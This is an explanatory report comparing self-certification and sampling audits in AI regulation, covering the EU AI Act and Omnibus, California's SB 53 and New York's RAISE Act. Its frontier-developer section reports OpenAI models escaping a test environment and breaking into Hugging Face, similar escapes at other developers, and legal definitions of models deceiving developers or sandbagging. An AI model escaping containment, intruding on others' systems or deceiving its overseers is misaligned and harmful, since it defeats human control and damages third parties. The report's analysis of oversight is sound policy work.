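# Sampling audits and self-certification in AI regulation

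## What are self-certification and sampling audits, and why does the choice arise?

Self-certification and sampling audits are two ways for a regulator to find out whether AI systems comply with the rules. In self-certification, a supplier formally states that its product or conduct meets a rule, and the regulator accepts the statement without prior outside checking. In a sampling audit, an outside party checks some members of a population, chosen so that every member might be checked. Income tax systems use both methods, since taxpayers declare their own income and the tax office examines a small share of the returns.

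In AI, the choice arises for two very different groups. The first is the makers of high-risk AI systems, which are systems for uses such as hiring or credit where the European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets safety and rights requirements. The Act leaves most of these makers to assess their own products. The second is the frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They publish frontier safety frameworks, which state the severe risks a company tests for and what it will do at set thresholds. Outsiders mostly have to take the company's word that it follows its framework.

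### Many systems, few inspectors

The systems are hard even to count. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes a market in which a few providers supply the general-purpose models inside "millions of downstream systems". It is uncertain how many of those will count as high-risk, and the duties that would reveal the number have not started. According to the digital rights network EDRi (2026), this year's amendments to the AI Act postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for many of the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

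The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models, has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. On 2 August 2026 the office gained the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request access to models, backed by fines of up to 3% of global turnover. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that would use these powers at 36 people. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding another 38 to monitor AI companies. Two months later the safety unit still had only about 40 people, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, so the recruits had either not arrived or gone to other units. The same reporting described staffing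 and budget limits as hampering enforcement. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had wanted at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

National bodies are mainly responsible for high-risk applications. Each EU state needs at least one market surveillance authority, a public body that checks products already on the market and can order their correction or withdrawal. Germany gave the main role to its Federal Network Agency. The cost estimate in the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the government's bill for carrying out the AI Act, allowed the agency 33.2 posts for specialist work and 9.8 for support. The bill became law on 22 July (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). The agency's posts are only part of the German total, since financial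 and product-safety regulators also have AI duties. Under the bill's estimate, the federal states and municipalities would bear about €33 million of the €49 million annual public cost. Preparations are less advanced elsewhere. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, lists delays in designating national authorities among the bottlenecks reported in the Commission's consultations.

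As a hypothetical example, if a serious audit of one hiring tool took one person two months, people in 33 posts who did nothing else would finish about 200 audits a year. In a market of 5,000 high-risk systems, they would audit about one in 25 each year.

AI systems also keep changing. Suppliers adjust the model, the software around it changes, and users find new uses for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". It proposes that audit findings lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them stop holding, which is sensible but would require much more auditing.

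A regulator in this position can accept suppliers' statements about every system, which gives broad but thin coverage, or it can examine a few systems closely. It can also require suppliers to hire private auditors, which moves much of the work off the public payroll. Discussions of the subject tend to get confused over this last option because "independent audit" and "spot check" sound like the same proposal.

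### Four separate choices

An inspection regime involves at least four decisions, and settling one of them leaves the others open.

Either the supplier or an outside body can check that a product meets legal requirements. EU product law calls this procedure a conformity assessment, whoever carries it out. An outside organisation that an EU state has designated to do these assessments is called a notified body. A third-party audit is a check by any body that is neither the supplier nor its customer.

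**How many they check.** All members of the population, or some.

A regulator can select systems or suppliers for audit at random or by risk. In a random sample, the probabilities of selection are known, so the results support an estimate for the whole population. In a risk-targeted sample, the regulator draws from those it thinks most likely to violate the rules or do harm. Both kinds of sample depend on a sampling frame, the list from which the regulator draws, and a system missing from that list cannot be selected. Inspecting only in response to complaints is not a sampling audit, because a supplier whose faults nobody notices has no chance of being inspected.

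The supplier may hire its own auditor, the regulator may assign one and charge the supplier, or the public may pay. The term "third-party" can describe any of these arrangements. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

The arrangements people usually argue about differ on several of these points at once.

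| Arrangement | Who checks | How many | How selected | Who chooses and pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification alone | Supplier | All | No selection | Supplier |
| Yearly third-party audit of every large developer | Outsider | All | No selection | Developer or regulator, depending on the law |
| Random inspection by a public authority | Outsider | Some | Chance | Regulator |
| Complaint-led inspection by a public authority | Outsider | Some | Complaint | Regulator |

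The yearly audit of every large developer is the case most easily mistaken for sampling. Suppose there are six such developers and the law requires an outside audit of each one every year. At one company the auditor cannot read all 3,000 internal incident reports, so she reads 60 of them, drawn as a sample. The developers themselves are not sampled, because all six know that an auditor is coming and there are no unaudited developers to draw conclusions about. What she learns from the 60 reports applies only to that company's reports. If the regulator instead picked two of the six companies by lot each year, that would be a sampling regime, though probably a poor one for so small a group.

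Davis and colleagues found that "audit" has no settled meaning in AI. In aerospace, they note, an audit uses independent external auditors, follows a traceable process tied to a standard, and gathers evidence at the same level as the requirement, so a requirement on the whole aircraft needs a test of the whole aircraft. Much of what is called an audit in AI lacks at least one of these features. They screened 4,259 documents for audits of how the parts of an AI system work together, and kept 58. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed an approach to auditing rather than applying an existing one.

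Evaluation measures what a model does, for example by trying to make a chatbot give dangerous instructions. Verification checks whether a claim about the model is true, for example by confirming that the developer ran the tests it reported and got the results it reported. Brundage and colleagues include both in their definition of frontier AI auditing, and add that the auditor needs deep access to non-public information. Self-certification can rest on plenty of evaluation, but no one other than the developer verifies its claims.

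### What an audit is for

An audit programme can find violators, deter violations, and estimate how common violations are. These goals conflict, as a made-up case shows.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 hiring tools, 100 break a rule against discriminatory scoring. The regulator can afford 50 audits. Audit sensitivity, the chance that an audit of a violator finds the violation, is 80%, and auditors never accuse a compliant supplier.

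If the regulator picks the 50 at random, it can expect 5 violators among them and will find about 4. That leaves about 96 undetected, but the sample is useful for estimating how common violations are. Four in 50 is 8%, and dividing by the sensitivity gives 10%, the true rate, though with so few audits the margin of error is wide. The regulator needs to know the sensitivity to make this correction, and one way to learn about it is the back-check, a second, independent check of a sample of cases that an auditor has already reported on.

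Now suppose the regulator has a decent risk score and audits the 50 tools with the worst scores, half of which are violators. It catches 20 of those 25, five times as many. But the 40% rate among the audited tools is not a reliable guide to the other 950, and it would be badly wrong as an estimate of the rate of discrimination in hiring software.

The possibility of an audit can deter violations even by suppliers that are never audited. Under the random scheme, each supplier has a 5% chance of being audited, and each violator has a 4% chance of being caught. Whether a 4% chance deters violations depends on the penalty and on how likely suppliers think they are to be caught. Under the targeted scheme, a supplier that knows its score is low has little reason to fear an audit.

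Self-certification does these jobs badly on its own. If all 1,000 suppliers sign the statement, the official record shows perfect compliance, and the 100 violators look the same as the rest. But self-certification has effects that an audit of 50 tools cannot have. It reaches all 1,000 suppliers, may push some of them to run tests they would otherwise have skipped, and leaves a signed claim for which a regulator can later hold the supplier to account. That accountability requires someone to check the claims at least occasionally, which is the main reason to treat sampling as a possible complement to self-certification as well as an alternative.

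### What governments have asked for so far

Governments have mostly asked suppliers to check themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers laws, guidance, strategies and bills as they stood at the end of July 2026 in jurisdictions including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. It excludes the United States and China, where the frontier developers are. It identifies 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying general-purpose AI, spread across sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party. The two groups overlap because some instruments allow either.

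These are counts of provisions, and a long guidance document can contain more of them than a short, binding statute. Self-assessment is also a wider category than self-certification, since a company can assess itself without making a formal statement to a regulator. But these caveats are unlikely to fully explain a ratio of three to one. The law also adds little force to self-assessment, since only six of the 136 provisions are binding, and only two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, apply to the company that built the model.

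Where independent checking does appear, it often comes from older kinds of regulation. For example, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects the financial firms it licenses to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. This is an ordinary part of vendor management, which now covers AI because banks buy it.

Schwab and colleagues also found that most provisions name a type of test without stating a threshold, a benchmark or what would count as failure. This weakens both regimes, because without a pass mark a supplier can hardly make a false statement of compliance, and an auditor will struggle to find a violation later.

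### Two populations

The survey concerns general-purpose AI, and even there, duties to evaluate tend to apply to systems in a particular use. High-risk applications are numerous and varied, with many suppliers, and a random sample of them could in principle be used to estimate how many break the rules. The main obstacles are money and the need for a sampling frame, which is a list of the systems that exist.

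Only a few companies develop frontier models. Legislators usually identify them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's Senate Bill 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, while the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25. Schwab and colleagues used estimates that put even Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada below the Californian threshold. Because the group is so small, a regulator can examine every company, and any sampling would be of the models, test records and decisions within each one.

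An audit can also miss problems if its sampling frame includes only released models. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so enforcement in this case was unclear, according to reporting that Uuk summarised. An inspector could have checked every model on a list of released models and still missed the incident. For reasons like this, Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, including the AI systems it uses only internally.

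The two populations are also connected, because hundreds of hiring tools may run on the same model. If that model has a fault, the tools may share it, so fifty audits of such tools amount to fewer than fifty independent observations. Even a thorough audit of the model would not rule out faults in the tools because, as Davis and colleagues stress, some failures arise only when a model is combined with other software and used by particular people in a particular workplace.

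## What do makers of high-risk AI systems certify about themselves?

Under the EU AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system certifies that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, no outsider examines the system or its paperwork before the maker sells it. For example, a company of 40 people might certify its own software that reads job applications, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and shows the recruiter the top twenty. The software might run on a language model from a much larger company.

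### From classification to the CE mark

The company first decides for itself whether its product is high-risk, and no authority has to confirm the decision. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. The employment entry covers software that filters applications or evaluates candidates, so the scoring tool is high-risk.

Article 9, on risk management, requires the company to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the tool against metrics and thresholds it has set in advance. The Act lets the company choose the numbers. Suppose the company requires the shortlisting rate for women to be at least 80% of the rate for men, while a competitor requires 90%. If both measure 85%, the first company can declare compliance in good faith, but the competitor must fix its tool first.

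Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, could narrow such differences, but they are late. This summer's amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), postponed the high-risk duties and gave that delay as one reason.

The company records all this in its technical documentation, which covers the tool's design, training data, test results, known limits and arrangements for human oversight. Small firms may use a simplified form. The Omnibus extends this option to "small mid-caps", which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as firms with fewer than 750 employees that also fall within a cap on turnover or assets. The developer of the underlying model has some of the information the company needs. The Act requires the two firms to agree in writing on what information and technical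 access the developer will provide, and the Omnibus adds fines for breaching that duty.

The conformity assessment follows a procedure called "internal control", set out in Article 43 and Annex VI. The company checks that its quality management system meets the Act's rules and examines its own documentation to see whether the tool meets the requirements. It also checks that the tool's design process and the plan for monitoring it after sale match the documentation. The company does not send the documentation to anyone, and Annex VI does not require any new test of the tool.

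A manager then signs the EU declaration of conformity, a short document in which the company takes sole responsibility for the tool's compliance. The company must keep the declaration and the technical documentation for ten years in case an authority asks for them. It adds the CE mark, which can be digital for software, to show that the tool meets EU requirements. It also registers the tool in an EU database, giving its purpose, a brief account of its data and logic, the countries where it is on sale and a copy of the declaration, but not the technical documentation.

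If the company later makes a substantial change to the tool, it must repeat the assessment, and it is the first to judge whether a change is substantial.

### Which systems need a notified body

Biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III that can require a notified body. The others, including systems for hiring, credit scoring, education and border control, go through internal control.

| Type of system | Who assesses it | High-risk duties start |
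|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics | Supplier | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric identification, biometric categorisation, emotion recognition | Supplier, if it fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices or lifts, where product law requires third-party assessment | Whoever that product's own law prescribes | 2 August 2028 |

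The delay in standards affects makers of biometric systems more than makers of hiring tools. Until the standards exist, a biometrics company cannot assess its own system and needs a notified body to do it.

For products, the high-risk label does not by itself require an outside assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it follows harmonised standards. The Omnibus keeps that option only if the manufacturer also applies standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Machinery is now handled separately, since the Commission will write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

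### Deciding that a listed system is not high-risk

A supplier whose system is listed in Annex III can still conclude that the system is not high-risk. Article 6(3) allows this if the system poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human review, or does preparatory work for an assessment. An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk.

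The scoring tool fails this test because rating applicants on their likely performance is profiling. But suppose the company removes the score, has the software sort applications "by relevance", and describes this as preparation for the recruiter's own reading. Recruiters with 400 applications will probably still read only the first twenty. Whether the sorting is profiling or preparation is a question of judgement, and the company makes that judgement even though it would bear the cost of the stricter answer.

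The company must write down its reasoning before it sells the product, hand it over if a national authority asks, and register the product. The Commission proposed to abolish this registration, but Parliament and the Council kept it, describing it in the Omnibus as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". They did shorten the entry by removing the short summary of the grounds for the decision and the list of member states where the system was on sale (points 7 and 9 of the relevant list in Annex VIII of the 2024 Act). The company still has to give the product's name and purpose and the condition it relies on.

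This saves the supplier very little work, since it has to document its grounds anyway, but inspectors lose more. The database will show which exemption a supplier claimed, such as "preparatory task", but not why, and a Portuguese authority will not be able to tell from the entries which exempted products are on sale in Portugal. Inspectors can still draw a sample of these decisions from the register. They will not find suppliers that never consider whether their product falls under Annex III, or that quietly decide it does not, because those suppliers register nothing.

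### Products already on sale

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The Commission had wanted the start of the high-risk duties to depend on standards being ready. Parliament and the Council rejected this and chose fixed dates (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), so the duties will begin in December 2027 whether or not the standards are finished.

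The requirements will not apply to every product on 2 December 2027. If a company lawfully sells one copy of its hiring tool before then, it can keep selling the same tool without a declaration, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030. Few software companies leave a product unchanged for long, so the exemption may end fairly quickly for most products. But it gives suppliers a reason to launch early and to describe later changes as minor.

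No hiring-tool maker has yet had to sign a declaration under the Act, so evidence on how often such declarations are false has to come from other products that suppliers certify themselves.

### What can contradict a false declaration

A market surveillance authority can start by asking for the documentation. It can also obtain data sets and source code, monitor systems remotely and order corrections, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. The Act allows access to source code only when the authority needs it and other checks have proved insufficient.

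An authority would learn more by testing the hiring tool. Under the EU's general market surveillance law of 2019, inspectors can buy a product under a cover identity and take it apart. They could also submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's name and compare the scores. The same law requires authorities to check products "on an adequate scale", but it doesn't set a number.

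Equality bodies and other fundamental-rights authorities can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test if the documents are not enough to determine whether discrimination occurred. Under the Omnibus, they also obtain AI Act documents through that authority, though they keep any powers they have under other laws.

Suppliers must report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them. These include breaches of fundamental-rights law, and so cover discriminatory scoring. But a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection and cannot compare it with other applicants' results. The bias shows up only in the combined results, which the supplier and the employer hold. The Omnibus lets employers as well as suppliers process sensitive data such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, but it does not require employers to look for bias.

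Anyone can complain to an authority, and the Commission expects complaints to be essential to enforcement. Employers must tell applicants when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, which gives applicants at least a starting point for a complaint. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, whose results certain users must send to the market surveillance authority from December 2027. A city council that buys the hiring tool would have to file this assessment, while an ordinary private employer would not.

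A wrong decision under Article 6(3) removes several of these checks at once. If the company treats its tool as exempt, it does not have to prepare the full technical documentation or report serious incidents, and the Act does not require employers to tell applicants that the tool is being used. Authorities can still investigate and reclassify the product, and they can fine a supplier that misclassified it to avoid the rules, but they first need some reason to suspect that it was misclassified.

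A supplier that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request is €7.5 million or 1%, again whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage, and the Omnibus extends this rule to small mid-caps. If the 40-person company has a turnover of €8 million, its maximum fines are €240,000 and €80,000. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €150 million could now pay at most €4.5 million for breaching its duties, compared with €15 million under the old rule.

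### Who would do the checking

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, the body that approves and monitors notified bodies. Many missed the deadline. In March, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted contact points for eight of the 27 states. By 17 June, according to a table from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, nine states had named both authorities, twelve had partly done so, and six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had named neither.

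Germany's Federal Network Agency, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), has since announced that it took up its duties, which include receiving complaints, on 29 July. The institute counts Denmark among the nine because a 2025 law names the country's digital agency, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports that Denmark still had no designated supervisor in August.

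*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, is far more optimistic and concludes that the states complied. A total that large presumably consists mostly of existing regulators whose remit could extend to AI, so it is weak evidence that they are ready to inspect AI systems. The lower counts are more informative, but even they record legal appointments and do not show whether an authority employs anyone who can test a hiring tool.

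All 27 EU member states have named their fundamental-rights authorities. But six states had no market surveillance authority in June, so the fundamental-rights authorities there had nobody to ask for documents or tests under the Act.

The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive responsibility for supervising AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, with exceptions for areas such as product safety and law enforcement. The 40-person company uses someone else's model, so it answers to a national authority. If the model's developer launched an identical hiring tool, the developer would answer to the AI Office. The office is also responsible for AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines, a category that Uuk notes now includes ChatGPT.

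For these systems, the office can enter premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, order access to a system and appoint independent auditors. It can impose the same fines as a national authority, plus penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company refuses to cooperate. It can recover its costs from companies that broke the rules, which might ease the staff shortage a little. The Omnibus provides for "adequate resources" for the office but gives no figure.

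The Commission has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Another channel is for companies that build on general-purpose models, so the hiring-tool maker could report a developer that fails to supply proper documentation. Whistleblowers may be the most useful of these sources because they can reveal test results that a company left out of its file.

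### What internal control catches and misses

Internal control is fairly good at catching missing work. A company that has no risk assessment, or has never tested its tool on women and men separately, will find the gap when it compares its file with the Act's list. Internal control can also catch honest mistakes. If the 40-person company did not know that its tool marks down applicants with career breaks, a proper test may reveal the problem, and the company has good commercial reasons to fix it before a customer notices.

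Self-assessment offers little protection against concealment. The company picks the test data and metrics and decides which results to write up. If it runs five bias tests and records only the one that went well, the file will look complete, and an authority that reads only the file will probably accept it. To find the other four, an inspector would need the raw test records, an employee willing to talk or a separate test. Self-assessment also doesn't help when a company wrongly exempts its product under Article 6(3), because the company then never carries out the assessment.

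Makers acting in good faith can also miss their own mistakes, because the people who chose a poor test are often the people who check whether it was good enough.

### The case for self-assessment

The supplier knows the system best because it has the training data, the development history and the customer complaints, while an outside assessor starts with whatever the supplier provides. A notified body can demand more data and further tests, but much of its work is still examining the supplier's file. For honest suppliers, who may well be the majority, an outside review would often repeat work they have already done.

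Internal control is also quicker and cheaper than assessment by a notified body. A company that substantially changes its hiring tool three times a year needs three assessments, which its own staff can do alongside the development work. With a notified body, it would pay a fee and wait in a queue each time. That would hurt a firm of 40 people more than a large competitor, and might discourage the smaller firm from making safety improvements that count as substantial changes. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act already asks too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly bought time.

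The most practical argument for self-certification is that the outside assessors are not yet in place. A state without a notifying authority cannot approve notified bodies under the Act, and the Omnibus acknowledges delays in setting up national assessment frameworks. As a stopgap, the Omnibus lets bodies already approved under product-safety laws assess the AI in those products if they meet certain conditions, and gives them 18 months to apply for approval under the AI Act. If every hiring and credit tool also needed an outside certificate in December 2027, many suppliers would have to stop selling or wait, including those whose products are fine.

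These arguments are strongest for the early years. The 2024 Act justified limited third-party assessment partly by certifiers' lack of experience with this kind of risk, and described the limit as suited to an initial phase. Article 43 lets the Commission move the other listed uses to notified bodies later. Before doing so, it must consider whether enough notified bodies are available and how well internal control has prevented harm. Suppliers' declarations cannot show how well harm has been prevented, so the Commission will need results from outside checks of systems that suppliers have already declared compliant.

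## What do frontier developers certify, and what has tested those claims?

Frontier developers certify that they follow the safety rules in their frontier safety frameworks, which they have largely written themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily published the first frameworks in 2023, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul that they would publish their own. California, New York and the EU have since given the frameworks legal force in different ways.

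### What a framework contains

A framework defines how capable a model would have to be to pose each severe risk, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. If tests show that a new model has reached that threshold, the framework requires specific safeguards before the company releases the model or uses it widely internally. The "High" category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works this way.

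The company itself chooses the thresholds and the tests, and decides whether a result counts as reaching a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The maker of a hiring tool does much the same under the EU's internal control procedure, but a frontier developer's framework is public, so outsiders can at least compare it with what the developer later does.

### How California made the document binding

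SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model above the law's compute threshold and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each of them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of internal use.

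The statute requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each matter but lets the company choose the approach. A developer could probably satisfy the item on outside assessors by explaining that it rarely uses any. It can also rewrite the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

With each new model, the company must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe what it removed and why. It must also keep the full text for five years, which preserves some evidence for a later investigation.

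No one routinely checks these claims. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but the Act gives it no power to inspect a company or test a model. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in more than $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

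### New York and the EU

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and the legislature later amended, follows the Californian model. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027. It differs mainly in creating an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that will assess large developers and report on them every year. A law in Illinois also follows the Californian model.

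The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with binding duties in the AI Act. Meta refused to sign it and has to show compliance by other means. Under the code's safety and security chapter, which covers models that pose systemic risk, a signatory writes a framework and sends the AI Office a report on each model's risks before selling it. The signatory also chooses and brings in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

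| Regime | What the public sees | What the government receives | Who can check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Framework, and a report on each new model | Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | Attorney general, by investigating and suing | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Framework, and a report on each new model | Incident reports, within 72 hours | New state office; attorney general, by suing | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
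| EU code and AI Act | Summaries, where needed to manage the risk | Full framework, a report on each model, incident reports | AI Office, which can demand documents and test models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The public therefore sees more under the American laws, although the European law gives the regulator more information. A watchdog group in California can compare a framework with a model report. In Europe, it may have only summaries and has to hope that the AI Office's small staff will make the comparison.

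### Is it enough to hold companies to their own promises?

SB 53 does not itself require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk that it identifies in a model already in use, as the American advocacy group ARI objected soon after the law passed in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). But the company must describe safeguards in a framework and comply with that framework, so it has a duty to the extent that it has promised something. This duty may be weak because the company can promise very little.

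Making the promises binding could even encourage vagueness. A company can be caught breaking a commitment to a specific safeguard at a specific threshold, but usually can't be if it has promised only "appropriate measures." Lawyers will presumably consider this when they advise on the next version of a framework.

The main defence of SB 53 is its flexibility. *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi, 2026), argues that AI changes so fast that early rules could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave the public exposed. SB 53 leaves the companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and the government can then verify their claims. The report concedes that California needs to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's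 writers has since moved to Anthropic, another to the Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

Flexibility is a good reason to let companies write their own commitments, but a state can still check those commitments. It could let each company choose its thresholds and send someone to confirm that the company ran the tests. Verification under the statute is limited mostly to reading what companies submit and suing them if something looks wrong.

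SB 53 also relies on employees to report problems. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who tell the attorney general or federal authorities about a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

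SB 53's whistleblower protections are strong, but they cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer on another team who sees a falsified test result may not be covered. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traced the narrow coverage to late amendments. "Illusion" is too strong, since California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report that a company has broken SB 53. But those employees lack SB 53's additional protections, and their position is weaker if what they report is dangerous but lawful.

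The last part of the defence is that large developers are liable for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. The exemption doesn't cover the separate duty to comply with the framework, so a company that honestly misreads its own framework could still be in breach of it. The first public allegation under the Act depended on a disputed reading of a developer's framework.

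### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "High" category for cybersecurity in the company's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53. The group argued that, at this level, the framework required special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

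OpenAI replied that the framework requires those safeguards only when high cyber capability is combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report it published with the model. It also said, citing proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy.

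Anyone can try to settle the dispute over what the framework means by reading it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The dispute over what the model can do is harder for outsiders to settle. OpenAI acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is a reason for doubt but not proof, and the Midas Project could not examine the internal evidence behind the experts' conclusion.

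OpenAI wrote the rule, explained its meaning in a document released with the model, and then judged that the model did not trigger it. OpenAI's reading may be correct, but a company trying to avoid a safeguard could take the same steps and publish much the same documents.

The complaint has no publicly known outcome. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Without a ruling, companies still do not know how a court would treat an ambiguous commitment, or whether a clarification published on release day counts. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little.

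### Why the July breach was not a reportable incident

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, California's SB 53 did not require the company to tell the state. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California considered the breach below the law's reporting threshold. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later and that none of these events triggered the law.

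The reason is the definition of a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and death or injury results;
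- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A break-in at a software company that injures nobody meets none of the first three descriptions.

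The fourth is the only one that could apply before anyone is hurt. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, summarise the definition as covering behaviour "outside of an evaluation", which would rule out the July breach because the models were being tested. But the statute itself excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception in question, and a test of hacking skill is arguably something else. The state would still have to show that the models deceived OpenAI, rather than simply escaped, and that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The developer judges all of these points first, because it decides whether to file a report.

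The EU code is broader here. Signatories are expected to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days, even if no one is injured, but it is unclear how far this applies to models not yet on the market.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to Constantin. Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI had opposed the original law, and the wording it proposed would probably have covered its own breach. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules that revive parts of SB 1047, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). That bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required an independent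 audit of every covered developer each year.

### What California is suing OpenAI for

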